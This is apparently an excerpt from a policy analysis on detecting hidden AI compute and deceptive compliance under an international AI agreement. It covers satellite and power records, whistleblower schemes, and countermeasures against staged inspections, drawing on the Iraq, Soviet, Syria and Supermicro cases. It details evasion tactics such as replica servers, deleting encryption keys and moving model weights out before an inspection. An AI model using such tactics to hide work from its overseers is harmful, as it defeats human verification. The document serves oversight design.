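Epoch AI's map lists 96 sites, with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power between them. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The figure had been about 15 per cent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch starts with the biggest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so the missing half is not evidence of concealment.

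Epoch warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing. Including Epoch's allowance for other equipment, an H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run about 69,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could reach the draft agreement's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about ten hours. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 1.5 megawatts, and one of 16 would need about 23 kilowatts, less than half the output of a 50-kilowatt car charger.

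Some large sites are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but a government trying to hide a data centre might accept the inefficiency. Baker and colleagues note that a violator could also build underground or underwater. That would probably cost more and involve more people, and few companies know how to build underwater.

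Images also don't show who is using the chips. Epoch sometimes cannot tell, because agreements to rent a data centre are often secret. A prohibited project could therefore rent space in a publicly known data centre.

#### The estimate for Huawei's Horinger site

Epoch's study of a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates how much images can establish about one site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) describe three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They ruled out the north zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four buildings that looked complete and had dense cooling equipment.

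The researchers judged whether the buildings were in use by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around the fans. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. The researchers assumed that Huawei had filled them with the chips it was selling about four months before each building opened, which gave an estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

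That estimate is precise enough to compare Horinger with the largest American data centre, which has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. But the two ends of its range are 105,000 H100-equivalents apart, which is far too wide a gap for finding a secret cluster inside the campus.

Horinger was also a test of measuring a known site, not of finding a hidden one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the opening of the first AI building to June 2025, so anyone watching had 20 months' warning. The estimate also relied on company disclosures, a local government notice and a reported figure for the share of server racks in use, none of which would be available for a secret site.

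#### Counting a whole country's data centres

An inspectorate cannot reliably find hidden computing capacity by subtracting what a country has declared from an estimate of its total, because the estimates are too imprecise. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They mapped more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 companies and put the total above 24 gigawatts. Even a 1 per cent error in their figure would be 240 megawatts, more than Horinger uses.

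### Electricity and permits

Electricity records could reveal smaller sites. A warehouse that used 1.5 megawatts day and night would stand out in a utility's billing data, though the same load would be almost impossible to notice at an aluminium smelter that uses hundreds of megawatts. Utilities sometimes find illegal cryptocurrency mines because they deliver more power to an area than they bill for, but this method would not find a research project that paid for all its power.

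Permits can provide more detail. In the United States, data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, their capacity and the owner's name. Permits describe plans, which can change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with official accounts and found inconsistencies. It concluded that official timelines, permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

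Both kinds of record are useful mainly against companies. A government running its own secret project could exempt the site from permits and tell the utility to alter the bills.

### What a project has to buy

A purchase can reveal a hidden project if the buyer's stated purpose doesn't explain the purchase. The best-known example comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq denied having made biological weapons. Inspectors had visited Al Hakam, its main plant for producing them, but Iraq said the plant made animal feed.

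Israeli intelligence gave the commission a lead about Iraqi orders for growth medium, the nutrient mixture laboratories use to grow bacteria. Inspectors followed up with the European companies that had sold the medium, and by early 1995 had established that Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of it in the late 1980s.

Iraq replied that hospitals needed the medium to diagnose infections. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them almost two centuries, but growth medium keeps for only a few years. Much of it had come in drums of 25 kilograms or more, although hospitals buy small packs because the medium spoils after opening. Inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin for a weapons programme.

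The inspectors worked from the suppliers' sales figures and a reasonable estimate of what hospitals use, so they did not need to catch anyone making anthrax. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar plausibility check for AI. Their example is a major AI company that claims to use $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations.

The check is weaker for AI chips because they have many ordinary uses. A bank might be able to explain buying a thousand H100s, which cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, though a dental supplier would struggle to. Thousands of companies could give a plausible reason for buying only sixteen.

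Smuggled chips would not appear in a register of legal sales, but a cluster of hundreds also needs network switches, cooling units and electrical equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of these parts for their records. Renting chips creates a customer account and a monthly bill. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s would cost about $1.4 million a month, which should be obvious in a small company's financial records. Those records can be forged, though Baker and colleagues think this is harder when staff have a safe way to report it.

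### Researchers who disappear

Hiring can also give a project away, because researchers who join a secret project may stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

An inspectorate could look for the same pattern among AI researchers. If eight specialists in training methods left their jobs in one year, stopped publishing and moved to the same city, inspectors would have reason to ask where they worked. The method works best for people with a public record, so it would find few signs of a project that trained its own recruits. Silence is also weaker evidence than it was in 1942, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret.

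Scher suggests that inspectors monitor public AI research, as the IAEA does with nuclear literature, because some violators may publish their results or organise events on principle. He also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project or as buyers of chips. Stings would catch some careless people, and might also make recruits to real secret projects suspect that they were dealing with the police.

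### Interviewing people who might know

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the mechanisms for finding covert projects, followed by two kinds of intelligence gathering and then interviews. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are well established, and he thinks they would probably be the most effective. They could also start work almost immediately, while much of the technology for monitoring chips still needs development.

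Baker and colleagues estimate how many people might have something to report. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, those for Llama 3 list 529, and those for Google's first Gemini models list 1,254. These lists leave out most of the people who built and ran the data centres. For an undeclared site, potential witnesses include construction crews, security guards, electricians, suppliers of chips and power, and finance and legal staff. An electrician would probably not know what the chips were computing, but could report that a supposedly empty warehouse had a new 1.5-megawatt supply.

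In an interview, a person may reveal a violation by accident. Inspectors can ask two colleagues separately what they worked on last March and compare the answers. People can agree on a story beforehand, but may have trouble keeping it consistent under detailed questioning. Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow scope that both sides agreed on in advance, to keep compliance interviews from becoming a search for trade secrets.

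They decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Scher includes lie detection in his catalogue but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. He thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. But as with searching documents, most alarms would be false. If 20 out of 20,000 researchers were lying and a test was right 80 per cent of the time, it would flag 16 liars and about 4,000 honest people.

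### How a whistleblower channel could work

A whistleblower reports a violation on purpose, so the main task is to make reporting possible and safe. Baker and colleagues assume that the violator may be a government that watches its researchers on camera and controls their computers. Encrypted messages would not help much in that case. They propose the following arrangement:

1. The inspectorate sets up a physically secure office near the company.
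2. The company regularly sends its relevant employees there, whether or not they have anything to report.
3. Each employee spends the same amount of time inside, so that a long visit does not identify a whistleblower.
4. The employee reads the company's declarations about his or her own work on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representative can see.
5. The employee can then tell the inspectorate in private if something is false.

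The fourth step matters because people may not know that they have seen a violation. An engineer might see nothing wrong with a two-week experiment until she read a declaration that the chips she used had been idle. The inspectorate would also take a digital fingerprint of the declarations to check that the company had not shown its employees a different version.

The company might keep an inconvenient employee at home or send an impostor. Inspectors could compare the visitors with publication records and social media, and check that each knew what someone in that job should know. An office that could see 100 people a day would need 13 working days to see all 1,254 Gemini contributors. A company with 100,000 employees, roughly the size of Amazon's cloud business, would take about four years, so the office would have to choose the most relevant people.

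This arrangement would not cover the staff of a secret laboratory, because nobody would send them to the office. It could still reach their former colleagues and people who work for the laboratory's suppliers, though both groups may know only fragments.

Automation would remove some witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect that people would still build and maintain data centres even if AI systems did all the engineering. They also suggest that developers could train these systems to refuse prohibited work and report it. A violator could undo that training, but whoever did so would be another potential witness.

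#### Rewards

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help. Scher reports that it has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues put the 2023 payments at about $600 million, which implies that the tips contributed to at least $2 billion in penalties.

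The SEC needed a large staff to get those results. It received more than 18,000 tips that year and rewarded 68 people, most of whom had probably submitted their tips in earlier years. An AI inspectorate should expect many useless tips too. Some might be false accusations made for money, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for independently confirmed allegations.

The SEC's formula would not work for a secret state laboratory, because there would be no penalty to take a share of. The inspectorate would need its own reward fund. A $10 million reward would replace 3 to 20 years of a senior AI engineer's pay, but would still be less than a third of the price of a 1,000-chip cluster.

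#### Legal protection

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Scher's later paper adds that this offer may need to include their families. Otherwise, a government could punish an escaped researcher by arresting relatives still in the country.

Existing AI laws protect a much narrower group. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who ran a small prohibited experiment might not qualify. California's general employment law protects employees who report violations of federal law to the government, so it would help more if Congress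 made the research illegal.

A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors across the industry. Like the FRONTIER Act, it had not become law by mid-September 2026.

The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Under the AI Act as adopted, the EU's general whistleblower protections apply to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The Act exempts research on models that have not reached the market, so a report about a hidden training experiment might not describe a breach.

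### Whether insiders in a closed state would talk

There are strong reasons to expect staff on a hidden project to stay silent. A government can choose loyal staff, watch them, control their travel and threaten their families. It can also divide the work so that few people know its purpose. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would overcome a major effort to keep staff silent.

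History suggests that people in closed states do talk, though rarely and often late. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had been running for about 15 years. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, which it had still denied in July. Kamel returned to Iraq the following February after being promised a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days. Cases like his could discourage potential whistleblowers.

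A large project is much more likely to leak than a small one. Suppose fear cut each person's yearly chance of reporting the project from the 5 per cent assumed earlier to 0.1 per cent. For a team of 50, the chance of a leak within a year would fall from 92 to 5 per cent, although it would reach 39 per cent over ten years. For a programme of 1,000 people, it would be 63 per cent within one year. These figures are also invented, but they suggest that whistleblowers would still be a useful safeguard against a national programme with its own data centre, and a poor one against a small laboratory.

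An inspectorate should therefore not treat the absence of whistleblowers in a closed country as good evidence of compliance. It should still offer a whistleblowing channel, which costs little compared with monitoring millions of chips. A government that knows one defector could expose its project also has a reason to keep the team small, which probably slows the work.

### Sharing intelligence

Intelligence agencies can investigate without the suspect's cooperation. Scher distinguishes watching known high-risk people and organisations, for example by intercepting messages or tracing payments, from searching for unknown projects. The search is harder, and he would start by working out who could run such a project. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START have let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other national technical means, and have forbidden interference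 with them.

Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies. These agencies have decades of experience, and an international body with the power to spy would be a new threat to every member. The IAEA has often learned of violations from governments instead of finding them itself. A country with weak intelligence services could rely partly on the great powers, since the United States and China would each have their own reasons to expose the other's cheating.

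The agency that holds a lead may not want to share it, because a photograph may reveal what a satellite can see and a detail from a meeting may reveal who was in the room. The agency could give inspectors only a location and a reason to go there, but then they would find it hard to judge how good the lead was.

Bad leads can do serious harm. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted that he had made it up. An inspectorate would want a second, independent source for a lead.

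Sharing intelligence can also compromise the inspectors. In January 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq as cover for its own eavesdropping. The United Nations replaced the commission that December. Hans Blix, who led the new commission, insisted that intelligence should go only from governments to inspectors. An AI inspectorate would need the same rule, because its staff would see commercial secrets as well as military ones.

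Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, even with good intelligence. A team can use one to test ideas and to run AI models that propose ideas and write the code for the next experiment. Running models takes relatively few chips, so the site can be small. The inspectorate can check what chips are doing only if it already monitors them. Reviewing training runs at declared sites would help only if the team needed one of those sites to scale up its discovery.

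### What inspectors missed in Syria

Syria shows how much a government can hide from inspectors who already doubt its declaration. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, supervised the destruction of the weapons, but from 2014 onwards they could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete.

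After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government opened the country to inspectors. Assad's government had declared 26 sites. According to a United Nations record of a March 2026 Security Council meeting, more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. If all of them were, Assad's government had declared only about a fifth of its sites.

The true share could be higher, because some of these suspected sites may prove irrelevant. By January 2026 the OPCW had visited 19 locations, four of which Syria had previously declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). In April, the OPCW (2026) reported that it had visited 20 since March 2025. At that pace, visiting 100 would take more than five years. The OPCW had also interviewed experts from the programme and collected 19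 samples, and 19 questions about the old declaration remained open.

Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that in May a team searched several undeclared locations that the OPCW considered a high priority and found dozens of chemical weapons. They included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta massacre* (2026) says the new government had by then arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

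The inspectors had rightly doubted the declaration for more than a decade, but they did not know which buildings to search. They made the breakthrough only after a change of government gave them documents, witnesses and free access. An AI inspectorate could easily spend years in the same position, aware that the accounts it had been given were inconsistent but without knowing where to look. It might also find less once it got in, because a research team can delete its files and sell its chips, while a rocket stays in a warehouse until someone moves it.

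By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs under renewed inspection, its first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 24 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation, the Syrian state news agency reported (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). France had warned the Security Council in June that the finds were "only just beginning to reveal the extent of the programme".

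## Countering staged inspections and false records

The Assad government kept inspectors away from the buildings that mattered. A violator can also let inspectors in and deceive them on the spot.

| Deception | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Staff clear a site before the visit | Arrive with little or no warning, and watch the exits |
| Dummy equipment replaces equipment that has left | Switch on a random sample |
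| A second, false set of records | Collect proof of the records as staff create them, and compare them with outsiders' records |
| Coached staff | Choose whom to interview, and ask about small details |
| Prohibited work under a permitted label | Rerun a random sample of jobs from the stored code |

### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

Supermicro is a Californian company that builds servers containing Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence: co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a buyer in Southeast Asia that ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for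 its own use. A logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

As the buyer's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team held back shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as though the buyer had enough data centre space for its purchases.

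*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips* (Gerut, 2026) recounts the indictment's allegations about three inspections. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's own staff to carry out the first, in late 2024. For a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun and Chang filled the buyer's warehouses with non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun expected to need about 100 people, plus forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus from the hotel. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance worker was elsewhere, at entertainment the buyer paid for. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses, and within days Liaw was placing new orders.

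The Commerce Department sent its own inspector in December. Before the visit, Sun and a broker removed serial number stickers with a hair dryer and attached them to the replicas. Sun then introduced himself to the inspector as "Michael", from the buyer's law firm.

The Justice Department's summary does not disclose what first made investigators suspicious. Its evidence includes the group's encrypted messages and surveillance footage of the relabelling. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had frozen shipments to the buyer before the indictment. Supermicro (2026) said the scheme had deceived federal authorities and the company's compliance team, so the replicas probably passed at least one inspection.

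Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant.

A replica server can pass an inspection that only counts boxes and reads stickers, but it cannot compute. Each H100 has a secret key, installed at the factory, that it can use to prove its identity. An inspector could open ten boxes at random, connect the servers to power and send each chip a random number to sign with its key. Even if half the servers were genuine, the chance of picking ten genuine ones would be about 1 in 1,000. The inspector would have to keep the servers off the internet, because otherwise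 a replica could forward the number to the real chip in China and return its signature. An eight-chip server can draw about 10 kilowatts, which is more than an ordinary warehouse socket can supply.

Simpler checks could also have tested the buyer's story. Epoch AI estimates that the orders contained about 80,000 chips, which would need at least 116 megawatts to run. The indictment states that the buyer could not store or use so many servers. A landlord could have confirmed whether the leases were real, and an electricity company whether the buyer had enough power for the chips.

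### How Soviet institutes received foreign visitors

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning biological weapons while building a large organisation, Biopreparat, to develop them. According to the National Security Archive, the cover story was that Biopreparat's work was civilian. This was hard to disprove because its institutes also did real medical research, which needs much of the same equipment.

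Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Little was known about him in the West, and officials at first treated his information with caution, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). The Spectator (1993) reported that American and British leaders raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev, who said he would look into it.

In January 1991 Soviet officials let American and British specialists visit four institutes, including Pasechnik's. The hosts knew the places and dates in advance. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who escorted the visitors, later recalled that his side had forgotten about a mill in Leningrad for grinding material into fine powder. It was too heavy to move. When a visitor asked what it was for, an official said it milled salt. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the visitors saw a chamber suited to testing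 how explosions spread germs, but the hosts insisted their research was defensive.

A laboratory worker at Koltsovo, in Siberia, told a British inspector that the institute there was working with smallpox, although the Soviet Union had declared that it kept the virus only in Moscow. Senior staff then denied the worker's account.

The visitors left with strong suspicions, but the hosts had an innocent explanation for each piece of equipment. Alibekov moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. In April that year President Boris Yeltsin issued a decree acknowledging the offensive programme. In January 1993 The Spectator reported evidence of continuing deceit.

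Even the defectors knew only part of what had happened, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to learn about the highest-level decisions. Western inspectors never got into the Defence Ministry's main biological institutes.

Pasechnik's information and the visits were more useful together, because he could tell inspectors what to look for and they could check whether the buildings matched his description. An AI inspectorate with a defector should combine information and visits in the same way, although it would find fewer objects too heavy to hide.

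### Surprise visits and random choices

A staged warehouse takes time to prepare, so inspectors should give less notice than staging it takes. The IAEA has used a small number of unannounced visits at plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges, under a rule that operators must admit inspectors to the sensitive halls within two hours.

The dates have to be unpredictable too. Suppose inspectors visit a laboratory once a quarter on a fixed timetable. A team could run a four-week experiment between visits with no risk of inspection. If the inspectors drew lots each week, with a 1 in 13 chance of a visit, they would still make four visits a year on average, but the chance of at least one visit during the experiment would be 1 − (12/13)^4, or about 27 per cent. The team would also have no safe period just after a visit.

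Short-notice inspections cost more than scheduled ones because inspectors have to be on standby and the company needs someone available at all hours to let them in. They also leave less time to protect secrets unrelated to the audit, so governments may resist them even if they are complying. One solution is to agree in advance which rooms and files need protection, so that staff can cover them quickly.

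Neither side should be able to influence the random choices. At the gate, each government could write down a secret number and give the other a digital fingerprint of it. Both would then reveal their numbers. If the site had 200 rooms, they would add the numbers, divide the sum by 200 and use the remainder to pick a room. The fingerprints would prevent either government from changing its number after seeing the other's. A host that disliked the result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the rules should treat that as refusing the inspection.

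Choosing inspectors at random also helps against corruption. Chang could allegedly arrange for a friendly auditor because he knew which audit was coming. An inspectorate could draw inspectors' names from a large pool on the morning of a visit, so that a violator would have to corrupt many of them to be sure that one would come.

### What could leave in 24 hours

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows up to 24 hours before a challenge inspection team gets access, but the actual warning could be longer. The United States and China both sit on the council that approves inspections, so either would learn of a request to inspect it before the 24 hours began.

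The table gives rough times for removing evidence, assuming a network connection of 10 gigabits per second.

| Evidence | Size | Time to remove it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a training method | Two pages | Under a second | Recipients' copies and people's memories |
| Code and logs of a small project | 10 gigabytes | 8 seconds | Backups and old laptops |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 140 gigabytes | 2 minutes | The network company's traffic records |
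| Sixteen H100s | Two servers of about 130 kg each | An hour, with a van | Delivery and electricity records |
| 1,000 H100s | 125 servers, about 16 tonnes | Perhaps a day, with a large crew | Cooling units, transformers and cables |

Guards at the exits would probably notice the last two. They would have much more trouble with the model, because seven copies of it would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. If the building has an internet connection, someone could also send the model out that way, so inspectors should monitor the network as well as the exits. They could measure how much data leaves without reading it, but even a 10-gigabyte transfer would be hard to notice at a busy data centre.

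Cutting the connection instead would be expensive. At a site that rents out 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, a day's interruption would cost $4.8 million. Scher and colleagues propose initially giving inspectors continuing physical access to monitored chips. Inspectors would then already be present at the largest declared sites, so the problem is worst at other buildings.

Deleting evidence is even easier than moving it. If a company encrypts its disks, staff can make everything on them unreadable by destroying the key, which may be only 32 bytes long. Uranium particles like those in Iran are much harder to get rid of. Anyone can write a false log and backdate it, but the particles are hard to fake because their mix of isotopes depends on how the uranium was processed.

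People and computers copy digital files all the time, which helps inspectors because a violator has to find every copy in backups, email attachments and laptops. A careful team can reduce the risk of missing one by keeping its work on a few isolated machines.

### Copying records before anyone can change them

Once inside, inspectors should copy the important records before they start interviews. Copying ten terabytes of code, logs and job schedules would take a little over two hours at 10 gigabits per second. A large company's entire storage could take weeks, so inspectors need to decide beforehand what to copy first.

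The company may object that the copy contains all its secrets. Inspectors could encrypt the copy, leave it in a sealed safe at the site, and split the key with the company so that neither could open the copy alone. In a dispute, both sides together could open only the relevant files. The company could block this by withholding its half of the key, but the inspectors would know that it had done so.

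#### Logs that show tampering

Copies made during a visit reveal nothing about changes made the day before. A tamper-evident log can. Each entry gets a fingerprint calculated from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

Each log entry gets a fingerprint, a 32-byte code calculated with a standard formula such as SHA-256. The calculation includes the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The company sends its latest fingerprint to the inspectorate each hour. If inspectors later recalculate the chain and get a different answer, they know that someone has altered, added or removed an entry. A team can therefore rewrite at most the last hour of entries without leaving a mismatch.

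The fingerprint protects secrets well, because the inspectorate cannot work out from it what the log contains. It also takes very little computing. Changing the company's systems and keeping old records that it would normally delete is a larger burden. Privacy law may also require the company to delete some personal data. The company could delete the entry and keep the fingerprint, but inspectors could not then find out what the entry had contained.

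A tamper-evident log proves only that nobody changed an entry after it was written. A company can still write a false entry, or run two logs and send fingerprints from the false one. The software that schedules jobs should therefore write each entry automatically before the job starts, and inspectors should check that no job can run without going through that software.

Auditors can also rerun some jobs to see whether the results match the log, as Shavit proposed for large training runs. Results may differ slightly between runs because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Rerunning 1 per cent of the 14.4 million chip-hours in the earlier data centre example would take 144,000 chip-hours and cost about $288,000 at $2 per chip-hour. In the invented medical-scan case, a rerun would stop the team from showing auditors a harmless program in place of the one it had used, though an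 expert would still have to recognise the method.

### Confirming records with outsiders

A second, false set of records is harder to maintain when other companies have their own records of the same transactions. A chip supplier has records of what it delivered, a bank of what it paid out, and a cloud company of how many chips a customer rented. In the Supermicro case, the buyer's payments passed through financial institutions in New York, where investigators could obtain the records.

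Auditors should contact the audited company's landlords and suppliers directly, using contact details they find independently rather than those in the company's files. Auditors of the Italian dairy company Parmalat accepted a forged letter confirming that an account held almost €4 billion. Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America said the account did not exist.

An outsider may also be part of the deception. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, over exports of AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Comparing records from several unrelated sources helps, because a corrupt salesperson can falsify a delivery but would have trouble changing the bank's and the electricity company's records too. However, the more companies an auditor contacts, the more likely one of them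 is to warn the suspect.

Records kept by outside parties are least useful for auditing small projects. A bank can confirm that a company paid for 1,000 chip-hours, but the bill won't show which training method the company tested.

### Coached staff and separate audit teams

Sun's "Michael" could answer for the buyer because the inspector spoke to whoever came forward. Inspectors should check identities against the payroll and pick some interviewees at random. The worker at Koltsovo was useful because they had apparently not learned the official answer.

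When inspectors question colleagues separately, they should ask about details that people have little reason to rehearse and that job logs or door records can confirm. For example, they could ask which job failed last Tuesday, who restarted it and where that person was sitting. Honest people forget things, so one wrong answer is only a reason to ask more questions. Long interviews take researchers away from their work, and some will want a lawyer.

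A second audit team can catch what the first misses or conceals. Brundage and colleagues include parallel teams in their highest assurance level. The two teams should work separately until both have written down their results. Their overlap then gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed:

estimated total = (problems team A found × problems team B found) ÷ problems both found

Suppose two teams separately check a log for false entries. One finds 12 and the other finds 10, including six that the first also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four may remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every false entry is equally easy to find. A clever deception is likely to fool both teams, which would make the estimate too low.

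Using a second inspection team roughly doubles the staff costs and lets twice as many outsiders see the company's secrets. An inspectorate might use parallel teams only at the sites that worry it most and at a small random sample of others.

### Signed statements with criminal penalties

The closest model in American law for Scher's proposed statements by five employees is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the offence is wilful. The act also set a maximum sentence of 20 years for anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation, whether or not they signed a certification.

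HealthSouth, an American hospital company, was an early test of signed certifications. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, signed a false one in August 2002. He went to prosecutors in March 2003 and later pleaded guilty. The former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The case suggests that having to sign a certification may help turn a subordinate into a witness, even when it does little to convict the chief executive.

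Prison sentences do not deter everyone. According to Gerut's account of the indictment, an executive at the buyer sent Liaw a news story about chip smugglers in March 2025 and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw reassured the executive and kept asking about orders. When a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests in August, he replied with sobbing emojis and carried on.

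Signed statements would probably have more effect on people at the edges of a scheme. Each statement should be narrow enough for the signer to know whether it is true. A data centre manager could certify that every job run last month appears in the log, and a purchasing manager could certify that the company has registered every chip it bought. A general promise that the whole company has done no prohibited research would frighten honest employees, who cannot know what every colleague is doing.

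The paperwork is cheap, but the threat of prison could make careful people refuse jobs that require a signature. A defence for honest mistakes and a private way to explain a refusal to sign would both help.

### When a government directs the deception

All these measures are harder for a company to defeat when it has to hide from its own government. If the government helps it hide, some of them become almost useless.

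| Measure | How a government could defeat it | What would still help |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise visits | Delay inspectors at the border or the gate | Inspectors who already live at the site |
| Tamper-evident logs | Order false entries from the start | Fingerprints from before the deception began |
| Banks, utilities and suppliers | Order them to change their records | Records held abroad |
| Interviews | Threaten staff and their families | Interviews abroad, and defectors |
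| Parallel audit teams | Control every domestic team | A team from a rival country |
| Signed statements | Promise not to prosecute, and punish refusal | Very little |
| Switching on sampled chips | Keep inspectors out of the room | The same test, if the inspectors choose the chips and bring the equipment |

Tests that inspectors carry out themselves are the most reliable check against staged inspections and false records. A government can order an electricity company to change a bill, but it can't make a replica H100 perform like a real one. For example, inspectors could put their own meter on a site's power cable and compare its readings with the job log. They would have to keep the meter sealed and check that no second cable bypassed it.

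A government also needs people to stage a deception, and any of them might report it. Suppose fear cuts each person's chance of doing so to 0.1 per cent a year, the figure used earlier for a closed state. A crew of 100, about the number Sun planned for, would still have a 10 per cent chance of a leak within a year. But deleting a small project's files might take only one person.

The usefulness of foreign records depends on where the project gets its chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so even a secret American project would probably use chips with records abroad. A Chinese project could buy Huawei chips through a domestic bank and run them on power from a state utility. If it also used an undeclared site, inspectors would have no earlier fingerprints and no meter on its power cable, and they would need a defector or an intelligence agency to tell them where to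 look.

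## Judging incomplete evidence and refusals

Inspectors will usually have to judge incomplete evidence, such as a job log that doesn't match the electricity bill or a manager's refusal to open a folder, because they will rarely catch a team running a prohibited experiment. Treating every such gap as a violation would lead them to accuse many honest laboratories, though they would probably never accuse any laboratory if they waited for certainty.

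### From a discrepancy to a finding

A graded scale would let the inspectorate act on weak evidence without making an accusation. The version below borrows from nuclear inspections and financial audits.

| Step | Evidence needed | What the inspectorate does |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained discrepancy | Two records disagree, or an automated screen flags a project | Checks its own figures and tells nobody outside |
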